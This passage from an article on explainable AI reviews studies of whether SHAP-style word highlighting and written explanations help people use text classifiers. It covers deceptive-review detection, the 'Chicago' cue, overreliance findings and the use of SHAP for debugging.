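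The most likely reason is that any highlighting made people follow the classifier more often. According to *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), the original report of that experiment, the classifier was 87% accurate. Someone who understood nothing about deception or the classifier would do far better than a person working alone just by accepting all its predictions. Following a bad classifier more often would be harmful.

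In the second experiment, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews. The average effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1, and even explanations written by experts did not help. Most people can already tell whether a review is favourable, so highlighting "excellent" adds little. Sentiment is a popular subject for SHAP studies, but highlighted words probably help readers less with sentiment than with most other tasks.

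Other research on whether explanations improve decisions is mostly discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding explanations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations based on input features increased overreliance without improving decisions, while showing similar examples reduced overreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Highlights combined with written reasons helped modestly, but in most conditions people working with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

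### Why "Chicago"?

Highlighted words can also confuse people because nothing explains why they are highlighted. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied a logistic regression that treats "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews and tended to use a hotel's full name, including the city. Someone who sees only the highlighted word is unlikely to guess this.

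Qu and colleagues showed eight people the classifier's predictions with highlighted words, then interviewed them. All eight were confused by the words alone, and when they tried to work out the reasons, they often made up wrong ones. The researchers then added a general pattern to each word, such as the tendency of fake reviews to mention prominent place and brand names. They had generated these patterns with language models from lists of the classifier's strongest words. Participants found the patterns easier to reason with, and most accepted some and rejected others. In a separate experiment with 220 people, those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only words.

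The patterns also worked to some extent on reviews from other cities. A classifier trained on Chicago reviews correctly labelled 74.0% of reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles when it used words, 71.7% when it used the patterns, and 77.9% when it used both.

However, a pattern that helps people judge reviews can mislead them about the classifier. The original regression has a weight for the word "Chicago", which has no effect on a review that mentions only New York. A reader who has learned that the classifier uses place names would expect both cities to affect its prediction.

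Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not change. Training explanations on the decisions people make after reading them can improve the results. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people trying to tell AI-written texts from human ones were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, 51.2% to 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with explanations trained this way. SHAP has no comparable step because its calculation does not take the reader into account.

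### Using SHAP to find faults

SHAP is easier to justify as a debugging aid than as a guide to what to believe. A developer can edit the text, rerun the classifier and retrain it, so a highlighted word only has to suggest what to test next. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer loses a few minutes. Someone deciding whether to believe a health claim usually cannot run such a test and may act on the explanation without checking it.

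The best example so far comes from González Silot and colleagues, who found "$" and "URL" among the top words for COVID-19 tweets. An accuracy score on the original dataset would have given them no reason to look for such cues. Respondents to Kokalj and colleagues' survey also thought that SHAP and TransSHAP were most useful for debugging and detecting bias.

Arora and colleagues' practice sessions are the closest of these experiments to a debugging task, because participants could see the highlights and immediately test their ideas on the classifier. Integrated Gradients helped under those conditions and LIME did not, so the choice of method matters. SHAP's benefit remains unmeasured. Researchers could test it directly by giving developers text classifiers with planted shortcuts and counting how many of the shortcuts they find with SHAP. A comparison group should get only a list of the most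 common words under each label, since that list is much easier to produce and would have revealed "(Reuters)" at once.
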